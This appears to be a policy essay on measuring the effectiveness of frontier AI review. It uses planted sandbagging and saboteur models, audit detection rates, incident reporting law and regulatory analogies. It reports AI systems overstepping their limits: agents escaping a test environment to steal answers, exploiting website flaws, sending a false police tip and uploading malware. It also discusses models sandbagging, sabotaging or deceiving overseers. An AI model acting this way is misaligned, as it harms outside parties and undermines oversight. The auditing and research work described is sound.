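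One encouraging result of the exercise was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it didn't reliably identify the sandbagging ones. But a review body mainly needs to know what a model can do, and it could learn that without proving that the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that learn to sandbag by themselves may be harder to restore to full performance.

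#### A test of a working pre-release audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing its models. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models.

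Bowman got all five models right. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that about 3% of the time. The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. He found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A review body that reads only the summary could miss dangers that appeared in its own tests.

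This test was easy in that the saboteurs had not learned to hide from auditors, and all of them sometimes did plainly destructive things. It supports the claim that Anthropic's audit would catch an obvious saboteur, but gives little evidence about whether it would catch a careful one.

#### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

*AuditBench* offers a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for one country's interests, with four combinations of training methods. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each one 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, its success rate ranged from 22% on the hardest group of models to 51% on the easiest.

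The scoring was generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. People would soon stop listening to a review body that raised ten suspicions about every model. On the other hand, a stronger auditor would probably have done better.

Some of the planted flaws may also have been too faint to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, apparently smaller than those in the main results. Only 7 met criteria the researchers had set in advance, such as showing the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts. The researchers' auditing method worked on all 7. If they had skipped the check and found nothing in the other 6, they would have reported a detection rate of 54%, even though those 6 may have had little to find.

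### What nine out of ten is worth

A review body that catches nine of ten planted flaws could still have a true detection rate well below 90%. The usual 95% interval for that rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. At a true rate of 55.5%, the body would catch nine or more of the ten flaws about 2.5% of the time, and at 99.7% it would catch nine or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

The same calculation gives the following intervals for the tests described above.

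| Planted test | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Human teams in the 2025 game | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Anthropic's agent | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Imaginary review body | 9 of 10 | 56% to 100% |

Even these wide intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the cases are not independent samples. The four human teams all looked for the same flaw, and one auditor judged all three saboteurs.

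This uncertainty matters for both safety and deterrence. Suppose a fifth of submitted models are dangerous and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 10% chance of being dangerous if the detection rate is 56%, and less than a 0.1% chance if it is 99.7%. For early repair to be worthwhile for the developer, getting caught must add a loss of about four-fifths of the repair cost at a 56% detection rate, compared with one-ninth at 90%. Catching 90 of 100 planted flaws would narrow the interval to between 82% and 95%, but no review body is likely to receive 100 specially prepared frontier models.

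### How many clean tests a safety claim needs

Testers face a similar problem within a single review, where a model can refuse every one of hundreds of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what this establishes, using the same formula that gives the bound for a run of reviews without an objection. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, a set of 520 requests, the size of the widely used public test set AdvBench, will reveal no harmful answers 59% of the time.

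To keep the chance of such a false reassurance below 5%, testers need:

- 299 requests if the model answers 1 in 100 harmfully
- 2,995 if it answers 1 in 1,000 harmfully
- 29,956 if it answers 1 in 10,000 harmfully

Comparing two models takes even more requests. If the old model's rate was 1% and the new model's is 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

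These figures assume independent requests, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If 520 requests come in groups of 25 versions, and results within a group are only slightly correlated (0.1), they provide about as much information as 150 independent requests. Kaur counts 100 attacks by one expert, each building on the last, as one independent attempt. Even a large test set may not cover the right dangers. UK AISI used 297 scenarios to study how models behave as research assistants inside AI companies, and still urged caution because its coverage was limited.

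Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to know both success rates, which they can estimate by attacking one model known to be dangerous and another known to be acceptable. This is a planted test with a harmless model for comparison. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the testers were not very good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns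 that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly if testers had little access or few resources.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that test the same model separately can estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 appearing on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so its detection rate seems to be about 50%. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, there are 20. In general,

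estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws found by both.

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws out of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain unseen. The estimate is rough. If the teams had 5 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would rise to 24, leaving 7 unseen.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams look in the same places, the estimate is too low. Suppose the model has 15 more flaws that appear only in languages neither team speaks. The teams' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 35. If the teams instead divide the work, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

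False alarms can also inflate the estimate. At NeurIPS in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The formula gives about 169 papers with ethical problems, including 127 that both sets of committees missed. More likely, reviewers were unsure what to flag, as Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest, and some flags were mistaken. AI testers can reduce this problem by confirming that an attack works before they list it.

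American and British testers could use the method if they examined the same version of a model and compared their lists of flaws only afterwards. It would not work if the Americans tested first and the developer fixed the flaws they found before the British began, because the two lists would then have almost nothing in common, even if few flaws were left.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Artificial flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which is a fair objection to planted tests. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Anthropic also accepts that its planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. But artificial flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models specifically to defeat the auditors,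 and point out that a model which sandbags by accident might show this in its written reasoning.

Researchers can't tell which effect is larger without knowing what real hidden flaws look like, but they can plant flaws of varying difficulty and report the results for each group separately, as *AuditBench* does. Missing an easy flaw is more informative than catching one. A reviewer who misses a model that openly deletes files will probably miss subtler sabotage too, but one who catches it may still miss the subtler kind.

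Tests would be more convincing if they reused real flaws. When a developer fixes a flaw found after release, it could keep the old version and later give it to testers who haven't heard of the flaw. OpenAI could have done this with the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found in 2025. Such tests would still leave out flaws nobody has found, which may be the hardest to catch.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test. The ethics boards had no reason to suspect one, but the AI auditors knew they were playing a game. Knowing this probably made them more alert, and may help to explain why Taylor's team flagged every harmless model. An official body would be hard to fool with an invented developer, because it knows all the companies able to build a frontier model. A real developer would have to submit an altered version of a real model. The body's managers could tell testers that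 some submissions each year will be planted, without saying which. If the testers then treated every model as a possible plant, real models would get the same attention as planted ones.

Even a realistic test measures what a reviewer catches with only one set of tools and instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, an automated auditing tool. Anthropic uses its own version of Petri. The study measured how strongly models seemed to cheat on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the AI auditor real software to make its scenarios more realistic lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and model. Giving it records of the model's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 for another pair. The effects on two other kinds of bad behaviour were inconsistent. A review body that changes its tools or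 instructions should therefore repeat its planted tests before relying on an old detection rate.

A reviewer may not be the best judge of its own results. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for independent checks on the quality of AI audits, and want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Planted tests would give such a body firmer evidence than an auditor's paperwork.

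### From finding a danger to stopping it

A reviewer can have an excellent detection rate and still have little effect on what developers release. Let a be the share of detected dangerous models that someone then fixes or holds back. The number of dangerous models released becomes

D(1 − pda),

where D is the number of dangerous models that developers finish, p the share they submit and d the detection rate. If developers submit every model, a reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous ones but persuades developers to act on only a fifth of them prevents 18% of dangerous releases. A reviewer who catches 50% and gets action on four-fifths prevents 40%.

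Planted tests have so far measured only d, not whether a reviewer's findings would stop a release. After Treutlein and colleagues' game, the auditor wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, but no executive in the game had a launch date to defend. A real release can go ahead even after testers find a problem, as when OpenAI released Astra after British testers had found that it sometimes attacked outside systems in simulations. The ethics-board test went further than the AI exercises because the boards' votes decided whether a study could go ahead.

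Measuring a in the same way would be awkward under a voluntary scheme, because the developer decides whether to release the model and would know that it had prepared this one as a plant. A few of its staff would have to keep the secret from the executives in charge of the launch until those executives had decided, and then stop the release if they decided wrongly.

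## Harm after release, and the outcomes nobody observes

Planted tests measure what a reviewer finds, but governments review models to prevent harm. A low number of incidents after release is not enough to show that review works, because incidents capture only part of the harm that occurs with review (H₁) and come mostly from models that the reviewer let through. They also don't show how much harm would have occurred without review.

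### A table with a blank row

Suppose a review body with a veto has approved 90 models and rejected 10. Two years later, 4 of the approved models have caused serious harm.

| | Serious harm after release | No serious harm after release |
|---|---|---|
| 90 approved models | 4 | 86 |
| 10 rejected models | | |

Nobody can fill in the second row, because the rejected models were never released. If all 10 would have caused serious harm, the reviewer caught 10 of 14 dangerous models (71%) and never stopped a safe one. If none would have, the reviewer caught none of the 4 dangerous models and blocked 10 safe ones. The first row could also change, since some of the 86 may do harm later or may have done harm that nobody traced to them.

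*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. Nobody learns whether a defendant would return to court unless the judge releases them before trial. The "labels" are the outcomes a researcher needs to evaluate the decisions, and they are selective because the decisions determine which of them can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem arises wherever officials screen people in or out.

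People can discover wrongful approvals, but they almost never discover wrongful rejections unless another country allows the product. A reviewer who worries about blame has a reason to reject doubtful cases, and outcome data will not show the harm this caution does.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can't reject models, so the second row is empty for them. They still face a similar problem when a developer fixes a flaw during review, because the public sees only how the repaired model behaves, not what the original would have done. For example, nobody knows how many attackers would have exploited the flaws that British testers found in OpenAI's safeguards.

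The outcome of a rejected case can be estimated from that of an approved case with matching records, but this fails if the decision-maker saw something that the records leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation and can give only a range of possible values for certain measures of error. To get a single estimate, it has to assume that the records contain everything relevant to which outcomes are missing.

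Another way to fill in missing outcomes is to treat a case as bad if several decision-makers consistently reject it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that did this. The method is reasonable if reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but if American and British testers rejected a model because they shared a mistaken fear, the method would wrongly label it bad.

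### Strict and lenient judges

A better remedy uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix. Some judges release more defendants than others, so a lenient judge's record shows what happens to people a strict judge would have detained.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 600, and 96 of them miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 800, and 176 miss theirs. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 80 extra missed dates, so the rate among those extra defendants is

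(176 − 96) / (800 − 600) = 40%.

Only 16% of the people the strict judge released failed to turn up. The strict judge was therefore right to see the defendants whom only the lenient judge released as riskier, although 60% of them would have turned up. This fills in part of the blank row, but not the outcomes for the 200 defendants in each thousand whom even the lenient judge detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same kind of variation to compare judges with a computer program that predicts risk. They call their method "contraction" because it shrinks the lenient judge's list. In this example, it would start with the 800 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the 200 the program rates riskiest. That leaves 600, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer than 96 of them missed court, the program's selection was better than the strict judge's.

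In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) applied the comparison to more than 420,000 defendants in two large American counties. They measured each judge's leniency from that judge's other cases, so a defendant's own case could not affect the measure. They linked court records to tax records to see what happened to defendants afterwards.

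Detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, as intended. But it made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and it had no detectable effect on future crime. There was weaker evidence that it reduced employment in regular jobs. A count of crimes by people on bail would have missed the harm to the people detained. These estimates concern defendants about whom judges would disagree, and detention might have quite different effects on someone whom every judge would detain.

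#### Why AI review cannot copy the bail studies

The method needs many cases, because only those on which reviewers would disagree provide information. It also needs nearly random assignment. If the strict judge got the most serious cases, differences in outcomes could reflect the cases rather than the judges. The lenient judge should release almost everyone the strict one would, and the choice of judge should affect the outcome only through the decision under study.

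AI review has few cases and no random assignment. Each country has one main review body, and developers and officials decide which models it sees. American and British testers may differ in strictness, but without a veto they don't directly determine which models are released. A stricter tester would also ask for more repairs, so even if two testers would both approve a model, the public could get a different version depending on which one reviewed it.

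Even a perfect experiment would need more frontier models than exist. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 80% of models, a strict one approves 60%, and half of the models they disagree about would cause serious harm if released. If 10% of all the models the strict reviewer assessed caused serious harm, 20% of the lenient reviewer's would. Researchers would need about 200 models per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting this very large difference.

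### Drugs after approval

Drug regulators can't observe what rejected drugs would have done on the market either, but they have decades of evidence about the drugs they approved. The most commonly cited study, by Downing and colleagues in 2017, covers new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. According to a summary in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of drug development, about one-third of those drugs later needed significant safety action, most often a new black-box warning.

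That review also cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new black-box warning or leaving the market within 25 years. Only half of the new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. AI review has existed for about two years, and developers often replace a model within months. Many problems that would take years to notice may never be traced to the model that caused them.

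The failure rate of review also depends on which later outcomes count as failures. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. The agency took some safety action for 36 of them (69%), typically about two years after approval. But only 6 (12%) got a new black-box warning, and only 2 (4%) left the market for safety reasons.

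#### Did review fail, or did monitoring work?

A new warning about an approved drug can mean that the reviewer missed something, or that later monitoring found a harm no reviewer could have seen. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including a case. If 500,000 people then take the drug, about 50 will have liver failure, and someone will probably notice the pattern. The FDA could have required a much larger trial, but patients would have waited longer for the drug.

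When a drug gets a warning about liver failure after approval, whether its review failed depends on the evidence available at the time. The review probably failed if the company's trials already contained several cases of liver failure, but if they contained none, the warning is a success for monitoring. Many warnings fall somewhere in between, such as when the trials contained a single ambiguous case that a reviewer might reasonably have dismissed.

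Some regulators also plan to learn more after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA's shift towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market, while companies increasingly use faster approval routes that can require fewer and shorter trials. Studies have linked faster approvals to more safety problems later. Faster review may be worse, but the same pattern would be expected if the agency had deliberately moved some of its checking to after approval.

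Successful products can receive more warnings because people keep using them. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 went on to receive full approval, and 26 of those (79%) had a later safety action, compared with 6 of the 11 that left the market (55%). With so few drugs, the difference could easily be chance, and even if it isn't, the drugs with fewer warnings weren't necessarily safer.

The same distinction applies to AI. If someone breaks a new model's safeguards with a method published a year earlier, the testers probably should have caught it. If the method is new, finding it quickly counts in favour of monitoring. A late discovery may also do less harm than it does with drugs, because a developer can sometimes repair a closed model within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

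### What California's reporting law has produced

A drug regulator receives reports of harm from doctors, patients and companies. The nearest American equivalent for frontier AI is California's SB 53, signed in 2025. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

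Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Officials could use them to learn about models that have not been through any release-based review.

So far the law has produced very little that outsiders can use. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office doesn't have to begin publishing its yearly anonymised summaries until 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that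 deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face was the first important test of this definition. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and stole answers to the test they were taking. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena thought the law arguably did not cover the incident, because it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said it "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

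A count based on SB 53 would therefore have left out the best-known AI incident of the year. If the Office of Emergency Services has no incident reports, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that nobody noticed the incidents, that companies didn't comply, or that the incidents fell outside the law's definition.

The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate only for an 18-day period in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, became public only when Reuters reported it. Voluntary disclosure has been more informative than the law, but it gives companies a lot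 of control over what the public knows.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, says California still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state seems to agree. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development.

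### Harm that happened before or apart from release

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems, including websites of federal, state and local agencies. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and got round restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects.

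Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. During an evaluation, Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used the flaw to run commands and finish its calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. While an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5, the model queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee.

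On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It was supposed to work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28.

A review tied to public release could not have prevented the research model's mistake, because that model had not been released. Refusing to release Mythos 5 would not have kept Anthropic's own researcher from using it either. The police tip, however, came from Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since 2025, so a reviewer who noticed its tendency to submit invented information might have persuaded Anthropic to fix that before release. But blocking the release alone would not have stopped an internal test.

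Testing can even cause harm. In July Anthropic reported more serious incidents during cyber evaluations. The company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which was live for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). An official reviewer who runs similar exercises risks similar accidents, and any damage counts toward H₁ for a world with review. The UK institute avoided this risk in its Astra tests by having other AI models simulate the outside world.

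#### Incidents appear when someone looks

None of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic reported in July had noticed the intrusions before the company told them. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and found incidents dating back to April. Without that search, the public record would have shown fewer incidents for those months, even though the models' behaviour would have been the same.

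The wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or about one per 120 million. That rate is nearly useless as a measure of risk because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, and most of the other transcripts presumably came from situations where a similar accident was impossible. It would be more relevant to divide by the number of cyber evaluations with an accidental internet connection, which would give a far higher rate.

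Comparing these incidents with earlier test results is more informative about the quality of that testing than counting the incidents. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, but considered these cases more serious. Its earlier tests had therefore found the right kind of problem but underestimated how serious it could get.

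Reporting rules can also change the number of known incidents. On October 9 the White House said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. If the number rises this winter, better reporting might explain the increase, even if models have become safer.

### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed models

Counting incidents per model and counting them per user can lead to opposite conclusions about whether reviewed models do better than unreviewed ones. Suppose a reviewed model has 100 million users and 20 reported incidents, and an unreviewed one has 1 million users and 1 reported incident. The reviewed model has 20 times as many incidents, but only a fifth as many per million users (0.2 compared with 1).

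Now suppose that the first developer monitors its model closely and discovers half of all incidents, while the second hardly monitors its model and only one incident in 20 is discovered. The true totals are then 40 and 20. The reviewed model has 0.4 incidents per million users and the other has 20, a rate 50 times as high.

Even that ratio would not measure the effect of review. Governments want to review the most capable models first, and those can do more damage. A company that submits a model voluntarily may already have been more careful. The users differ too, since a bank's staff and an anonymous hacker will not ask a model for the same things. With good data, researchers could adjust for capability and usage, but they would still have to guess how many incidents went unreported, and a modest error in that guess could reverse the result.

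### Catastrophes too rare to count

Much of the case for review rests on disasters that have not happened. Suppose each frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without review and a 0.5% chance with it. Halving the risk would be a large benefit, but after 50 models the chance of having seen no catastrophe would be 61% without review and 78% with it. A clean record would therefore raise the odds that review works by a factor of only about 1.3. As in Kaur's comparison of two models' answers, telling these two rates apart would take thousands of observations, and each observation here is an entire model.

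The total number of incidents can even rise when review reduces expected harm. In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe does 100,000 units of harm and a minor incident does 1. Without review, a model has a 1% chance of catastrophe and causes 20 minor incidents, so its expected harm is 1,020 units. Review focused on the worst dangers halves the chance of catastrophe, but minor incidents rise to 30 because developers have less time for small problems. Expected harm falls to 530 units, while the incident count rises by half.

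Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could provide more data. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events and security failures before anyone gets hurt, which would include incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the same safeguards prevent both. If review halved the number of near misses, it might have halved the risk of disaster too, or it might have stopped only the less competent models and reduced that risk by much less.

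## Records and sampling that would make the effect measurable

Much of the evidence that outsiders lack would exist if developers and reviewers had to record their plans, findings and decisions at the time. Most current proposals focus on the reviewer's decision, which is the easiest part to publish but reveals little about models that never reached a reviewer.

### Five outcomes and a yearly count

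De Mooy proposes that every American review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, release only to a limited group, a fixed delay while officials gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons tied to published standards. Each year they would publish how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress.

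A fixed list of outcomes would settle some arguments about labels. GPT-5.6 would count as a limited deployment and the order against Anthropic as a restriction. The White House would have had to commit to an outcome for GPT-5.6, which it declined to do in July.

Readers still couldn't tell from the yearly figures whether a reviewer deters developers from submitting unsafe models or misses nearly all of them. In the three-body example, Bodies A and C would each report 100 models reviewed and about 2 restricted. The list also omits withdrawals and repairs that developers make without a formal condition. Officials could record both with little effort.

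### What the bills and other plans would make public

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would make the largest developers disclose, before each release, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it. Disclosing what they did would be valuable because it connects a finding to a change in the model. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the two sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act.

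The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a report with every new frontier model, giving the model's release date, the results of risk assessments and the extent of outside testing. The reports would have to be machine-readable, so anyone could compile them into a list of releases. A developer could postpone the report for a confidential deployment.

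The FRONTIER Act would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed private auditor, which would report at least every six months and recommend fixes. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor its plans, and the auditor would then judge whether they were enough. These exchanges would show how often developers act on what reviewers find, which planted tests have not yet measured. But developers would have to publish only the auditor's report, with redactions, and not their replies, and the Act would exempt the material sent to the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could therefore work out how often developers followed the advice, but outsiders probably couldn't.

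*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was expanding the bill's incident reporting and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may change the bill further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the revised version among three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of the others, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

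Requiring officials to decide before release whether to block a model would make the record easier to interpret. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a plan from the think tank Third Way, objects that neither the Great American AI Act nor the July FRONTIER Act requires anyone to make that decision. Without it, the absence of an objection could mean that officials were satisfied or that they never examined the model. Sexton wants mandatory vetting, with evaluations "as transparent as practicable", but doesn't specify any figures officials should publish.

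Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, with independent experts and open-source developers on its board, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, and formal rules could follow once the testing proved "effective and robust", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Someone would have to judge whether the testing was effective, and a year of approvals would not be enough evidence. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* adds that the body would promote good practice for model cards, also called system cards, though developers would presumably still decide what to include.

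The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes mandatory disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model. These requirements would produce good records of interventions and might expose politically motivated ones, but they would provide no information about dangerous models that officials let through.

The nearest deadlines come from the White House. CNA reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and that their board committees are to review compliance by the end of January 2027. CNA lists no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings, so the companies could meet every deadline without outsiders knowing whether any model had become safer.

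### How ethics boards came to be judged on their paperwork

American research ethics boards have had this problem for decades. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two responsible agencies, the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections, check whether boards follow the rules but had not assessed how well the boards protect research participants, largely because they had not worked out how. In 1998, an inspector general had recommended work on performance measures.

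In the meantime, the agencies counted what they could observe. In the warnings the FDA sent to boards after inspections between 2010 and 2021, the most common complaints were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Boards that keep good minutes may well review studies more carefully, but a board can keep good minutes and still approve a dangerous study.

GAO suggested better measures, including mock study plans (a form of planted test), audits by other boards, and surveys of researchers and participants. The government then asked SACHRP, its advisory committee on research protections, for advice. SACHRP (2023) recommended more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but conceded that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness" and noted that well-trained members can still be overworked. It also wanted grants for research into better measures. In June 2024,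 GAO's recommendation was still only partly addressed.

AI review could easily be judged the same way, by counts of activity such as models tested, audits completed or safety plans published. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. These audits can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company with a weak safety plan could pass by following it. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly audits would also require the auditor to judge whether the plan was adequate.

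### A register of planned releases

A register would list every planned release above some threshold, whether or not the developer submits the model for review. It would mainly reveal non-use that occurs because developers don't submit their models. For Body B, it would show 100 planned releases and 82 reviews, which means 18 models bypassed review. For Bodies A and C, it would show 100 of each, so the register couldn't be used to distinguish between them.

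If developers had to register a model when they began training it, and the entry stayed on the register after they dropped the project, officials could ask why they dropped it. The answers would give a little information about deterrence. Officials would still miss models that developers repaired before review, because those would appear as ordinary submissions.

The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers, but the register would not list their planned releases. The EU's duty to notify the Commission of the most advanced models comes closer to a register of planned releases.

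A register is useful only if its entries are accurate. Ethics boards must report how many studies they have under review, and the agencies use the figures to choose which boards to inspect. GAO found 96 organisations that had given the same number for every board they ran, 301 boards in all. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, which made its workload look eight times as large as it was. The Office for Human Research Protections did not verify the numbers.

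Register entries for publicly launched AI models would be easier to check than those for cancelled or purely internal models, because a public launch is hard to hide. Officials could compare the register with developers' computing bills, or ask employees to report missing models in confidence.

### Random checks of models that stayed outside

The register can't show whether the 18 models that bypassed Body B were dangerous. In the example all of them are, but Body B doesn't know this. If it gives every unreviewed release a one-in-four chance of being checked, the expected number of dangerous models in the sample is

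18 × 1/4 = 4.5.

At a detection rate of 90%, testers would recognise about four of these as dangerous, and the chance that they would find none is 1%. If they picked five models and all five proved dangerous, they could be fairly sure the problem was widespread, because that would happen about 1.5% of the time if only 9 of the 18 models were dangerous.

Body C's testers, who catch 9% of dangerous models, would find nothing about two-thirds of the time if they checked the same 18 models in the same way. A random check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence unless planted tests have shown that the testers are competent.

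Real samples would also be smaller. If eight models go unreviewed and two are dangerous, a random sample of two would include neither dangerous model 54% of the time, so officials would do better to check all eight.

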